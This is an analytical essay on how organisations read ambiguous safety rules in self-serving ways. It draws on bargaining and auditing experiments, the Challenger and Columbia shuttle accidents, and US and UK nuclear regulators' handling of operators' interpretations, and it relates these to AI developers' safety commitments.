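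Safety commitments also differ from lawsuits because the people who bear the risk of a lenient reading often have no part in the decision. Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, tested a similar situation in a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money a powerless recipient gets. The dictators chose between a fairly even split and a less generous one that also made the recipient's payment depend on a lottery. Some dictators knew that the lottery had a 50% chance of paying out, while others did not know the odds. Dictators chose the less generous option more often when the odds were unknown, even though people usually dislike unknown odds and so should have seen that lottery as worse for the recipient. Apparently, not knowing the odds let them tell themselves that the recipient would probably be fine.

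The 2005 version of Haisley and Weber's study, *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness*, found that "dictators", the players who decide how money is shared, viewed unknown odds favourably even when they could earn money by being accurate. The effect disappeared when they had to stick to the attitude towards unknown odds they had held before they had a reason to change it. An organisation could apply the same remedy by writing down worked examples of what a rule requires before it has a product waiting for release.

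In a bachelor's thesis reviewing these experiments, Muharam found no consensus on whether people exploit uncertainty more when they don't know the odds. He contrasted Haisley and Weber's result with that of Garcia, Massoni and Villeval, who found that people used uncertainty as an excuse for giving less to charity, but did so about as much when they knew the odds as when they did not. On that evidence, people would exploit uncertainty about how likely an accident is as readily as they exploit an unclear word.

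Some evidence comes from a field study of Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards, reviewed in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997). The two sides often argue about pay by pointing to comparable districts, and practised negotiators on each side tended to list as comparable the districts that helped their own case. Words like "comparable" cause similar trouble in safety commitments. However, Autor's lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), note that the negotiators may have answered strategically and that the study, which was not an experiment, may have missed some other factor.

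### Whether the bias can be reduced

Telling people about the bias does not help much. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that students who learned about it expected their opponents to show it but seemed to consider themselves immune. Asking people to write down the weaknesses of their own case worked better. In the experiment, 98 business students bargained over the motorcycle lawsuit in 49 pairs, and the students in 23 of the pairs listed their weaknesses first. Only one of those pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26. The two sides' predictions of the judge's award differed by an average of about $4,700 among pairs who made the list and $21,800 among those who did not.

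Later results were less encouraging. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, tested the technique on 468 students from twelve US law schools. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in the students' predictions of what a court would do, but not in their judgements of what would be fair. The bias was stronger in students who disliked ambiguity and wanted a definite answer. Stark and Milyavsky also describe a study in which a similar prompt failed to make practising lawyers less overconfident about their actual cases. The researchers who ran it suggested that people resist such prompts more when they have a lot invested in the outcome. The same may be true of a company about to release a product, since it has a great deal invested.

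### Accountants, auditors and the value of precise rules

Accountants and auditors apply unclear standards for a living, so they are a better comparison for a safety committee than students. In *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996) asked experienced auditors whether a client could use an aggressive reporting method, one that flatters its accounts. The right method depended on whether the client could "reasonably estimate" a certain amount.

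Hackenbrack and Nelson gave each auditor one of two accounting standards. Deciding that the client could estimate the amount justified the aggressive method under one standard and the conservative method under the other. US accounting has had rules of both kinds. A company that could reasonably estimate a probable loss had to record it, which lowered its profit. A company that sold goods with a right of return could record the sale immediately, and so report the profit sooner, only if it could reasonably estimate the returns.

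The experimenters also varied the engagement risk, which is roughly the danger that a client will lead to a lawsuit or damage the auditor's reputation. Auditors allowed the aggressive method at moderate risk and insisted on the conservative one at high risk. In both cases they interpreted the standard to support their choice, so their reading of "reasonably estimate" followed from the decision they wanted to reach. The experiment does not show whether they believed their readings or only found them useful, and outsiders cannot tell this about most companies either.

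In two experiments with tax practitioners, replacing a vaguely worded disclosure standard with a stricter numerical one did not make their decisions less aggressive. Practitioners had used the latitude in the vague wording to support aggressive reporting, and under the numerical standard they judged the supporting evidence more generously instead. For example, an adviser who needs a position to have a one-in-three chance of surviving in court can estimate the chance at 40%.

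If an AI developer replaced "meaningful" help for novices with a pass mark on a test, its staff could no longer argue about the word, but they could still argue that the model passed for reasons that would not help a real novice. A precise threshold still has some value, because outsiders can check a disputed test result more easily than an opinion about what "meaningful" means.

### How a reading becomes routine

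An organisation's first interpretation of a rule often outlasts the people who made it. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at the University of California, Berkeley, studied this in American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate but gives little detail on how to comply. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers recommended as protection against lawsuits. These measures also suited employers because they demonstrated good faith while leaving managers largely free to hire and promote as before.

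As more employers adopted the measures, Edelman argued, people came to equate them with compliance. Judges then began to treat the existence of a grievance procedure as evidence of fair treatment, sometimes without asking whether it worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some claims of harassment by supervisors if they could show that they had taken reasonable care, for instance through a complaints procedure, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use it. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the law takes part of its content from the organisations it regulates.

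Edelman accepted that some of these offices and procedures improved employers' conduct, so a reading that suits the regulated party can still have real effects. Her account also explains how a reading can persist after the interest that produced it has gone. A personnel officer who set up a grievance procedure in the 1990s was following professional practice and was not necessarily trying to benefit the employer. The same could happen with the outside testing that AI developers promised in the Paris Call if their shared habits came to define what the promise requires.

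In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of NASA, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process inside a single organisation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers observe something that departs from what their design allows, find a technical reason to accept it, and then treat it as normal when they judge the next departure. Each step may be small and well documented, but the steps can add up to a large departure from the original requirement. Banks can drift in a similar way, as JPMorgan did when its traders repeatedly exceeded their risk limits in early 2012.

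### Challenger: erosion that became an acceptable risk

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. Under the original design, the gas was not supposed to damage the rings at all. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned about 0.05 inches into a ring 0.28 inches thick.

Tests by engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, indicated that an O-ring could lose considerably more material than it had lost in flight and still seal the joint. The engineers concluded that they had a safety margin. Erosion had been a sign that the joint was not working as designed, but they now accepted it up to a certain depth. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, rejected this reasoning because the rings were not designed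 to erode. Erosion that reached a third of the way to failure therefore did not show that the joint was three times as strong as it needed to be.

In December 1982 NASA stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup. Its rules required a backup for any part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, but in March 1983 managers waived that rule for the joint. The damage grew worse in 1985. Gas blew past a primary ring during an unusually cold launch in January, and in April it burned through another primary ring and damaged the ring behind it. NASA's booster managers then imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolved or waived the problem. The project manager waived it for each flight that followed.

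On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger if its booster joints were colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature in their flight experience. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. A joint failed the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules, and had not knowingly broken them to keep to a schedule, as many people concluded. NASA had procedures for accepting risks, and its staff used them at each step. On her account, Challenger is a case of sincere but mistaken interpretation. The evidence supports her better on the early years than on the last one. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his superiors in writing that the booster joint could cause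 a loss of human life. By then at least some people inside the programme no longer believed the accepted reading. Their doubts did not reach the senior officials who approved the launch, who the commission found did not know about the launch constraint or its waivers.

### Columbia: debris that became a maintenance matter

The shuttle's external fuel tank was covered in insulating foam. NASA's specifications required that no debris come off the critical part of the tank during launch, apart from material that heating would normally wear away. A more general requirement was to prevent any shedding that could endanger the crew or the vehicle, or disrupt preparations for the shuttle's next flight.

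Foam came off the shuttle on its first flight in 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 of its heat-shielding tiles. The board that investigated the later accident found foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which it had usable pictures. Because foam had never caused the loss of a shuttle, managers came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. This reading did not fit the text well, because the general requirement also covered debris that disrupted preparations for the next flight.

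In October 2002, a large piece of foam broke off the ramp where the fuel tank joined the space shuttle's nose and struck a booster. NASA had classed earlier foam losses from that ramp as in-flight anomalies, which staff had to resolve or explain before the next launch. This time managers ordered a study of the cause but did not class the loss as an anomaly, and they let two more shuttles fly before the study was due. On the second of those flights, on 16 January 2003, foam from the same ramp hit Columbia's left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers regarded foam as a maintenance issue and did not pursue them. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

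The investigators objected that managers made engineers prove that the shuttle was in danger instead of requiring proof that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same demand the night before Challenger's launch. This reversal is one reason a routine reading is hard to challenge. Once foam loss counts as normal, anyone who wants to treat it as a hazard must produce evidence, and managers control the resources for getting it.

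Columbia seems to confirm Vaughan's theory, but it is not an independent test, because she worked with the investigation board and helped write its comparison of the two accidents. The NASA cases also differ from the dispute over OpenAI's rule, because the debris requirement was fairly clear when NASA wrote it and became negotiable only as flights that violated it landed safely. An organisation can therefore come to read even a plain rule in its own favour, provided it can move the exceptions into a flexible category such as "acceptable risk".

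### When organisations read rules strictly

Organisations sometimes choose the stricter reading. The auditors Hackenbrack and Nelson studied became conservative when a lenient decision could hurt them. In 1986 the legal scholars Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed that a firm that is unsure what standard a court will apply may take more care than the law demands, because each extra precaution also makes the court less likely to find against it.

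Suppose a lenient reading saves a company $1 million, but a regulator that rejected it would impose costs of $10 million. The lenient reading is worth the risk only if the chance of rejection is below 10%. If the chance is really 20%, a company that estimates it accurately will choose the strict reading. But the bias in the experiments affects this estimate. Staff who put the chance at 5% because they find their own argument convincing will choose the lenient reading and expose the company to an expected penalty of $2 million. A $30 million penalty would still deter them, because even at 5% the expected penalty would exceed the $1 million saving. Where no one can impose a penalty, as with the promises AI companies made in Paris, reputation is the only incentive to choose the strict reading.

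The experiments may also exaggerate what happens in a company. A student who has had a role for forty minutes has no professional reputation to protect, no specialist colleagues and no time to reconsider. A safety committee has all three, and a single stubborn member can force it to examine another reading, but its members usually work for the same employer and share the same stake. Experience alone does not seem to remove overconfidence. Stark and Milyavsky cite research on about 2,000 California civil trials, in which 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants did worse at trial than if they had accepted the other side's offer, and the number of years a lawyer had practised made no difference. But that research covered only disputes that failed to settle, where overconfident people are probably more common.

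The accident histories have a similar weakness. Investigators reconstructed NASA's decisions about O-rings and foam because fourteen people died on Challenger and Columbia. Engineers in other organisations accept small departures from a specification every day, and many of them are right, but no commission investigates when nothing fails. The two accidents show how a lenient reading can take hold and persist, but not how often organisations adopt one or how often it turns out to be wrong.

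## Readings that err on the side of safety, and whether regulators accept them

NASA's managers read their O-ring and foam requirements in a way that saved time but was dangerous. A reading that saves time is not always dangerous, and an organisation may gain or lose by adopting a conservative reading, meaning one that errs on the side of safety. The US nuclear industry has left an unusually full record of such readings, because its operators have interpreted their own limits for decades and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has written down which interpretations it accepted and why.

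### What a nuclear operating limit requires

A reactor's technical specifications set limiting conditions for operation and tell operators what to do if the plant does not meet one. For each situation, such as one emergency pump being out of service, they give a required action and a completion time. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), part of its enforcement manual, defines a required action as a remedial measure that operators must take within the completion time. A typical specification might give them 72 hours to repair the pump and, if they fail, another six hours to shut down the reactor.

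Whether the clock starts usually depends on whether the equipment is "operable". Under the standard definition, a pump is operable if it can perform its specified safety function and the power supply, cooling water and instruments it needs for that function also work. The specifications also require regular tests, known as surveillances, and equipment that clearly fails one is inoperable. An operator can save money by reading any of these terms generously, for instance by deciding that a weak pump is still operable or that a longer deadline applies.

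### Cheap readings and safe readings

One reading of a commitment may cost the operator more or less than another, and may leave the plant safer or less safe. All four combinations occur at US reactors.

| | Safer than the alternative | Less safe than the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs the operator more** | Setting an automatic shutdown to a lower power than the licence specifies | Shutting down as the licence requires when the shutdown itself adds risk |
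| **Costs the operator less** | Staying at power during a short repair when a shutdown would add risk | Running at full power when the licence requires a reduction |

Safety usually costs money, so the lower shutdown setting and the full-power run are unsurprising. The other two cases arise because changing a reactor's power is hazardous. The NRC has historically regarded steady operation at power and cold shutdown as a plant's two safest states, and moving between them as riskier. An operator that has to shut down for a minor fault therefore loses electricity sales and may also make an accident slightly more likely.

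A shutdown that adds more risk than it removes does not err on the side of safety, but such shutdowns are easy to overlook because nuclear engineers tend to call any shutdown conservative. In February 1993, internal auditors at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas reviewed the plant's in-house interpretations of its technical specifications. According to the inspection report NRC (1996), they warned that the interpretations could lead staff to break the rules, or to make "overly conservative" shutdowns without considering other risks.

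A safe interpretation can still be wrong about what the licence requires. The wording may also support an unsafe one, as the NRC once had to concede to Wolf Creek.

### The 1997 guidance on operators' interpretations

In the 1990s many operators kept collections of interpretations to help their staff understand difficult specifications. Under the NRC's 1997 staff guidance, *Licensee Technical Specifications Interpretations*, the NRC does not endorse or recognise these documents, and they have no legal authority over how a plant runs. They must never contradict or change the wording, meaning or intent of a specification. The guidance applies to any interpretation that an operator develops without the NRC's approval or involvement, regardless of who wrote it.

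An operator that wants a recognised reading can apply for a licence amendment that changes the specification's wording. It can instead add a clarification to the "bases", the document that explains the reasons for each specification, although some such changes need the NRC's approval under the regulation 10 CFR 50.59. Or it can ask the NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation for a written interpretation of what the specification was intended to mean.

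Inspectors cannot give this recognition. The guidance describes a case in which an inspector's signature on an operator's interpretations made it look as if the NRC had approved them. The NRC called this unacceptable and told inspectors never to concur in an interpretation or take part in approving one. They should still check interpretations against the specifications. If an inspector is unsure what a specification requires, NRC staff settle the question through an internal procedure. If an inspector finds that an operator is clearly breaking the rule and the operator disputes this, the inspector takes the matter to NRC management.

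This arrangement protects the NRC from being bound by a conversation at a plant, but it is slow. An operator with an urgent question at night cannot get a recognised answer from the one NRC employee likely to be nearby.

Better drafting reduces the need for such answers. The NRC observed that plants with older specifications tended to have more interpretations, while many that had adopted its improved standard specifications had none. But it told inspectors not to judge a plant by the number of interpretations alone, and to look also at how the operator reviewed them and whether staff understood them.

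OpenAI's note on the "intended meaning" of its misalignment rule resembles these in-house interpretations because the company wrote it without a regulator's involvement. OpenAI had no equivalent of the NRC, which a nuclear operator in the same position could have asked for a written answer.

### A safer number that the NRC still called improper

The main example in the 1997 guidance concerns a reading that made a plant safer. The pipes that carry steam from a pressurised water reactor's steam generators have safety valves, which release steam if the pressure gets too high. When one valve is out of service, the remaining valves can't release as much steam in total, so the reactor has to run at lower power. The plant's specifications therefore required operators to lower the setting of an automatic trip, which shuts down the reactor if its neutron flux, a measure of power, rises too far.

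The reactor system's supplier then found that the settings in the specifications were too high, by as much as 31% of the reactor's rated power. For example, if the specifications put the trip at 80% of rated power with one valve out of service, and the error was the full 31 points, the trip should have been at 49%. In that case, operators could have run the reactor at 70% while complying with the licence, even though the remaining valves might not have coped with the steam in an accident.

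The operator wrote the corrected settings into an interpretation of its specifications. This would cost it money, because it would have to run at lower power and sell less electricity whenever a valve was out of service. The NRC nevertheless cited the case as an example of an inappropriate interpretation, and said the operator should clearly have applied for a licence amendment.

The operator was right to correct a dangerous error at its own expense by using safer numbers, but it should not have presented them as a reading of the old ones, since nobody could honestly interpret "80%" to mean 49%. An amendment takes time, and the NRC did not want the plant to go back to the old settings in the meantime. Under the same guidance, any operator that discovers an error in its specifications should restrict operation, as appropriate, until the NRC can process an amendment.

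There are also practical reasons to insist on an amendment. Until the licence changed, the specifications still permitted the dangerous settings, and a later manager could have withdrawn the interpretation without asking anyone. The NRC had also not reviewed the corrected numbers. If an operator may replace a licensed limit whenever its own figure is safer, the operator must also decide which figure is safer, and experiments on self-serving judgement suggest it might not always judge this correctly.

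### Safer limits as a stopgap

Engineers call a specification nonconservative if it is too weak to protect the plant even when operators obey it. The trip settings were one example. The NRC's *Dispositioning of Technical Specifications That Are Insufficient to Assure Plant Safety* (1998), a letter to all reactor operators, explained how to deal with such errors. An operator may impose "administrative controls", internal instructions to keep to a stricter value than the licence requires. The NRC accepted these as a short-term correction but expected the operator to make a timely application to amend the licence.

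Some operators had introduced stricter controls but had not finished correcting their specifications. One found that the water level its specifications required in the plant's emergency cooling source might be too low to cool all its emergency equipment in an accident. It told staff to keep the water higher and drafted an amendment request, but put it off while preparing for an outage. It never reported the problem, and the NRC learned of it about a year later. Another operator found that its limits might not protect the fuel if someone withdrew a control rod by mistake. It introduced stricter controls, added a clarification to its specifications and did nothing more until the NRC raised questions.

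Both operators could argue that their plants were safe in the meantime, and the NRC did not say otherwise. It was concerned that a temporary measure could become permanent without review. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Licensee Actions to Address Nonconservative Technical Specifications* (2016), guidance from the industry's trade association, describes an even longer delay. In October 2009 an operator found that its limits on reactor pressure and temperature were nonconservative, and it began to keep the reactor vessel warmer than the licence required at certain pressures. By November 2013, after several postponements, it had neither done the supporting calculation nor applied for an amendment. The NRC found that the operator had committed a violation by failing to correct the problem promptly, but rated the violation at the lowest level of safety significance and issued no formal citation.

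The NRC and the trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), then disagreed about what "prompt" means. The regulation on corrective action requires operators to correct problems promptly but sets no deadline. In its 2016 guidance, NEI concluded that the timetable should depend on the problem's importance to safety. That reading suits operators, because the problem poses little immediate danger at a plant already running on stricter internal limits.

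NRC staff took a firmer position in *Dispositioning of Technical Specifications That Are Insufficient to Ensure Plant Safety* (2019), a draft they discussed with the industry, not final policy. They objected that "prompt" was binding even without a numerical deadline, and that reviewing licence changes was itself an important part of the NRC's oversight. They said operators should typically finish the correction by the end of the next refuelling outage, although complex cases could take longer.

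The industry and the NRC staff settled on a text that included neither the industry's complaint about undefined words nor the staff's usual deadline. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Licensee Actions to Address Nonconservative Technical Specifications* (2020) still ties the timetable to safety significance, but it includes a reminder to operators that complying with a nonconservative licence would not necessarily keep the plant safe. The NRC endorsed this version in December 2020 (NRC, *Licensee Actions to Address Nonconservative Technical Specifications*, 2020) and withdrew its 1998 letter. After several years of revision by both sides, the guidance still treats "prompt" as a matter of degree.

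Under the 2020 guidance, an operator may need to apply a stricter value at once if a specification is too weak. This internal limit must be compatible with the existing specifications, so staff usually obey both. If a specification is stricter than safety requires, the operator must still keep to it, even if sound calculations support a looser value.

Meeting the letter of a licence may not protect an operator that knows the licence contains an error. Suppose a licence requires 50,000 gallons of fuel for an emergency diesel generator, but engineers discover that the generator would need 55,000 to perform its safety function. An operator with 52,000 gallons meets the fuel requirement, but its generator may still be inoperable. The operator would then have to take the required action for an inoperable generator.

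Under this system, an operator may, and sometimes must, adopt a safer reading immediately, but only as a stopgap. The Nuclear Energy Institute advises that administrative controls cannot be the permanent solution. The operator usually needs an amendment, although it can sometimes revise its safety analysis to show that the existing limit is adequate. In the meantime, some operators insert a coloured page into their specifications to show staff which limit is wrong and which instruction to follow instead.

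### Readings that were cheaper and less safe

By 2012 the NRC was more worried about operators who read their limits too loosely. Its *Technical Specification Interpretation and Operability Determination* (2012), voluntary guidance for inspectors, reported that findings linked to poor decision-making had increased since 2007, and suggested that a growing number of operators might be interpreting their specifications nonconservatively. Inspection findings are weaker evidence than a survey of all operators' decisions, because inspectors find more of what they look for, but the guidance includes specific cases.

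At River Bend, a reactor in Louisiana, a faulty valve caused a mismatch in the flow of water through the recirculation system. The specifications required operators to reduce power below 77.6% within one hour and to shut down the affected loop within two. Another clause allowed 12 hours to shut down the whole plant. The operators followed only the 12-hour clause, kept the reactor at 100% power, and returned the valve to service after about 4.5 hours.

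After the first hour, River Bend ran at least 22.4 percentage points above the permitted level for about three and a half hours. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, roughly River Bend's size, that is about 780 megawatt-hours of extra output. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the operator would have earned about $39,000 more than if it had reduced power on time, before counting the cost of shutting down the loop.

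The NRC concluded that the failure to reduce power was a violation. The operators' reading had some logic, because a clause that gives people 12 hours to shut down can look like an alternative to the earlier steps. On that reading, they fixed the valve with hours to spare. But if operators could choose the longest deadline, the one-hour and two-hour limits would have no effect.

Operators at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts mistook a testing schedule for a deadline for action. They had just tested the control rods, which slow or stop the nuclear reaction, when the system that shows the rods' positions failed. The specifications required them to declare any rod without a position reading inoperable and insert it fully within three hours. They believed this did not apply until the next test was due, 24 hours after the last one. But the test interval governs how often operators must look for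 a fault, and they already knew of one. The NRC found a violation here too.

San Onofre, in California, is a harder case because its operators turned out to be right about the equipment. When one control rod assembly failed to move during a test, they suspended the test, and after about five hours they confirmed that the fault was in the control system and the assembly was not stuck. The specifications allowed six hours to deal with an assembly that could not drop into the reactor when needed.

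San Onofre's operators had nevertheless decided not to apply that specification, partly because the control system had failed before and they had never seen a stuck assembly. The NRC criticised the decision as nonconservative because the test procedure clearly identified a failed test. NASA's managers had reasoned similarly about foam that had never destroyed a shuttle. San Onofre's operators had better evidence, including a known fault in the control system, but they had not confirmed it when they decided.

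A measure taken for safety can also reduce one risk by increasing another. At Perry, in Ohio, staff worried that maintenance might accidentally close valves and interrupt the cooling of a reactor that was already shut down. They cut power to the open valves nine times in six days. This protected the cooling but meant that the valves could not close automatically to seal the containment if the water level fell. The NRC's guidance does not allow operators to disable equipment for convenience.

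Operators could not justify a reading by showing that other plants shared it, either. McGuire, Harris, Robinson, North Anna and San Onofre had each connected a tank of emergency cooling water to a purification system that was not built to withstand an earthquake. They kept treating the tank as operable without evaluating what would happen if the purification system failed. The NRC told inspectors to question the practice wherever they found it. It challenged an industry practice, unlike the judges in Edelman's account of civil rights law, who came to accept what most employers did.

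### The $100,000 penalty at Wolf Creek

The Wolf Creek plant had 45 interpretations in use, which it called "clarifications", when NRC inspectors visited in October 1996. In April 1997, the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (EA-96-470) proposed a $100,000 fine because several clarifications conflicted with the plant's licence and staff had broken the specifications by using some of them.

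One clarification allowed staff to keep two charging pumps available while the reactor was in cold shutdown, although the specifications allowed only one. Two of these pumps can push enough water into a cold reactor to create dangerous pressure, even though a spare pump may sound like a precaution. Another clarification let staff treat tanks of emergency cooling water as operable while an alarm was sounding, provided the actual level and pressure were within limits. The specifications required staff to treat the tanks as inoperable. Inspectors noted that the alarm did not affect the tanks' ability to work, so this reading was probably harmless.

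A third case shows that an operator gets little protection from the regulator's later approval of a practice. Wolf Creek's specifications required staff to run each emergency diesel generator for 24 hours and then test within five minutes whether it could restart while hot. The plant's clarification let them do the restart test at another time, after a two-hour run. In 1994 they did the restart test about a month after the 24-hour run. The NRC amended the licence in August 1996 to allow separate tests, which suggests that it saw little danger in the practice. It still cited Wolf Creek for separating the tests before the amendment.

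The NRC accepted that the main violation had low actual safety significance. It imposed the penalty mostly because managers were involved and because compliance with technical specifications is fundamental to the licence. Wolf Creek's staff had blamed a "mind set" that let them apply operational knowledge to the specifications, sometimes at the expense of compliance.

The base penalty was $50,000, and the NRC doubled it after finding that Wolf Creek had not corrected its errors promptly or thoroughly enough. On 16 January 1997 the NRC told Wolf Creek that one clarification was wrong. The clarification allowed staff to cool the reactor, which can speed up the nuclear reaction, while a neutron monitor was out of service. Wolf Creek disagreed and left it in force until 21 March. Nobody had used the clarification, but the NRC treated keeping it available as a violation. Wolf Creek could have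 withdrawn it, asked for a formal answer or applied for an amendment, but had done none of these.

The NRC also followed the wording when it favoured the operator. Wolf Creek's specifications limited how unevenly power could be spread across the four quarters of the reactor core, and required staff to find and correct the cause of an imbalance before increasing power. The operator took this to mean that the duty did not begin until just before 24 hours had passed. Inspectors had listed this among the readings that contradicted the licence, but the NRC reconsidered, decided that the wording supported Wolf Creek, and found no violation.

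The NRC still considered the reading nonconservative. If a control rod were stuck without anyone knowing, operators could increase power during those hours and eventually damage the fuel. Yet the NRC only promised to discuss its concern with the operator separately. Enforcement can therefore depend on whether a reading fits the words rather than on whether it is safe.

### When obeying the text would add risk

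Sometimes neither a generous reading nor an amendment can solve an operator's problem in time. A pump may need ten more hours of repairs when the specifications allow only two, and everyone may agree that a shutdown would be more dangerous than the wait. The NRC can then issue a notice of enforcement discretion, a temporary decision not to enforce a limit. Both sides acknowledge that the operator is still violating its licence, so neither has to read the text as permitting the longer repair.

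The NRC grants this discretion only for an unexpected problem that the operator could not reasonably have avoided and that a licence amendment cannot resolve in time. Complying would have to cause something like an unnecessary shutdown, an inappropriate test, or a loss of power during severe weather that endangers an already weak electricity grid. The NRC will not grant discretion for planned maintenance, for a violation that has already happened, or to let a reactor exceed a safety limit. The operator must make the case and follow the specifications if the deadline arrives before the NRC has decided.

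The operator must also show that waiting would cause no "net increase" in radiological risk. The manual interprets this phrase more loosely than it sounds, since it accepts a minimal increase within the range of normal maintenance. One way to show this is to calculate the added probability of damage to the reactor core:

added probability = (damage rate with the equipment out of service − normal damage rate) × duration

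The added probability should be no more than 5 in 10 million. Suppose a plant's normal rate is 1 in 100,000 per year and a broken pump raises it to 4 in 100,000. Over five days, the added probability is 0.00003 × 5/365, or about 4.1 in 10 million, which is acceptable. Over seven days it is about 5.8 in 10 million, which is too high. The operator can reduce the risk by, for example, postponing other maintenance so that backup equipment stays available. It can also make a defensible argument without numbers.

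Discretion rarely lasts more than five days. Under the manual, an operator that wants longer must explain why the NRC could not process an emergency amendment in that time. But the manual's list of what a request must contain requires the same explanation for anything over 72 hours. The inconsistency shows that regulators' own rules can be unclear too, though it may matter little in practice because the NRC describes its time limits as guidelines.

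This procedure gives operators a lawful way to take a safer and cheaper course than the one the text requires. It also takes the decision away from the operator, who would profit from it. A senior NRC regional official grants the discretion with headquarters' agreement, after NRC staff have made their own assessment of the risk where time allows. A separate rule lets operators depart from the specifications without asking the NRC first when an emergency requires immediate action to protect the public.

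### The British alternative

The United Kingdom relies less on detailed limits that the regulator writes into the licence. Its Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to each nuclear site licence. Many of them require the operator to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for a task, such as inspecting, maintaining and testing equipment that may affect safety (condition 28). The operator decides how to do this, writes down its arrangements and must then follow them. ONR can require the operator to submit particular arrangements for approval, and once they are approved the operator cannot change them without ONR's consent.

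Condition 23 requires the operator to produce a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that an operation is safe, and to identify the limits on which safety depends. These limits become operating rules that the operator must obey. A British operator that found its trip settings were too high would therefore have to correct its safety case and rules. Unless ONR had chosen to approve the old settings, the operator could put the safer ones into force itself, and would then be legally bound by them. In the United States, such settings would remain a stopgap until the NRC amended the licence.

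The British approach also makes it harder to defend an unsafe reading by pointing to the text. The NRC could not cite Wolf Creek for its reading of the power-imbalance rule because the text supported the operator. ONR could argue in a similar case that an arrangement allowing such a delay was not adequate, even if staff had followed it exactly. But "adequate" is vague, so an operator that has followed its own procedures cannot be sure it has complied with its licence.

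Operators can still revise an inconvenient limit, but they have to justify the change to the regulator. In 2018, inspections of a reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland found about 370 cracks in its graphite core, more than the 350 that the safety case then allowed. The operator, EDF, kept the reactor shut and prepared a new safety case that allowed more cracks, rather than trying to reinterpret the existing limit. The new evidence persuaded ONR to permit a restart in August 2020, after EDF had lost more than two years of production.

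## Explaining a rule versus changing it

A clarification explains what a rule already meant, and an amendment changes what it requires. EDF sought an amendment at Hunterston B when it submitted a safety case that allowed more cracks. If it had argued that fine cracks never counted towards the limit of 350, it would have been offering a clarification.

An organisation that has already crossed a limit gains more from clarifying the rule than from amending it. If the rule never meant what critics thought, the organisation's earlier conduct did not break it. An amendment applies only from the day it takes effect, and someone else may have to approve it. Organisations therefore have a motive to present amendments as clarifications.

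### Tests of wording, timing and direction

Suppose the nuclear operator promised to repair its pumps "promptly", and its managers later announce that this means within seven days. The announcement passes the wording test if someone who had only the earlier text, and knew nothing of the case at hand, could have read it that way. "Promptly" can mean within seven days, so the announcement may be a clarification. If the operator had promised repairs within 24 hours, nobody could have read that as seven days, and the announcement would be an amendment whatever the managers called it.

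An organisation passes the timing test if it announced its reading before needing it. Managers who define "promptly" on the sixth day of a repair know which definition will suit them, which they wouldn't have known while every pump was working. A reading announced late can still be right, because people often notice an ambiguity only when a case exposes it. OpenAI's note on the ambiguous wording of its misalignment rule fails this test because it appeared with the release that depended on it.

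The direction test is whether the new reading lowers what the organisation must do. A lower requirement may be justified, but the organisation should have to give a reason for it beyond the fact that the words could be read that way.

Only the wording test follows from the definitions, but timing and direction help outsiders decide how far to trust the organisation's own answer to it. They matter most for vague commitments, which can support almost any reading and so let their author change more without editing the text. If for ten years the operator's staff had repaired every pump within two days, reading "promptly" as "within seven days" would fit the wording but still relax the promise as everyone had understood it.

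### How US nuclear operators sort their changes

The US federal regulation 10 CFR 50.59 determines which changes a nuclear operator may make without a licence amendment. It covers changes to the plant and procedures described in the operator's safety analysis report, and tests and experiments not described there. Any change that would require new wording in the technical specifications, however small, needs an amendment. The operator checks every other change against eight criteria, and must apply for an amendment if the change meets any of them.

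Four criteria cover dangers that the safety report already analyses. The operator needs approval if a change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction, or the consequences of either. Two more apply when a change could cause a type of accident, or a malfunction with a result, that the report does not analyse. The last two apply when a change would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactivity, or would depart from a calculation method that the safety report relies on. An operator that decides it needs no approval must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

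"Minimal" is vague, but industry guidance endorsed by the NRC defines it numerically for radiation doses. An increase is minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. If an accident would expose someone to 10 rem and the limit is 25, the gap is 15 rem and the operator may add 1.5 without approval. The next change starts from 11.5 rem. After ten such changes the calculated dose could reach about 19.8 rem, nearly double the original, although each increase counted as minimal and the total never exceeds the limit.

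An operator can also use this procedure to change a rule without admitting it, as happened at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. The plant's technical specifications required two independent outside electricity supplies for its emergency equipment. According to the NRC's guidance for its inspectors, staff withdrew the breaker connecting one supply to an emergency circuit, so nobody could switch that circuit between supplies. They did not declare the supply inoperable, because the operator had earlier edited the explanatory "bases" of its specifications to allow this arrangement.

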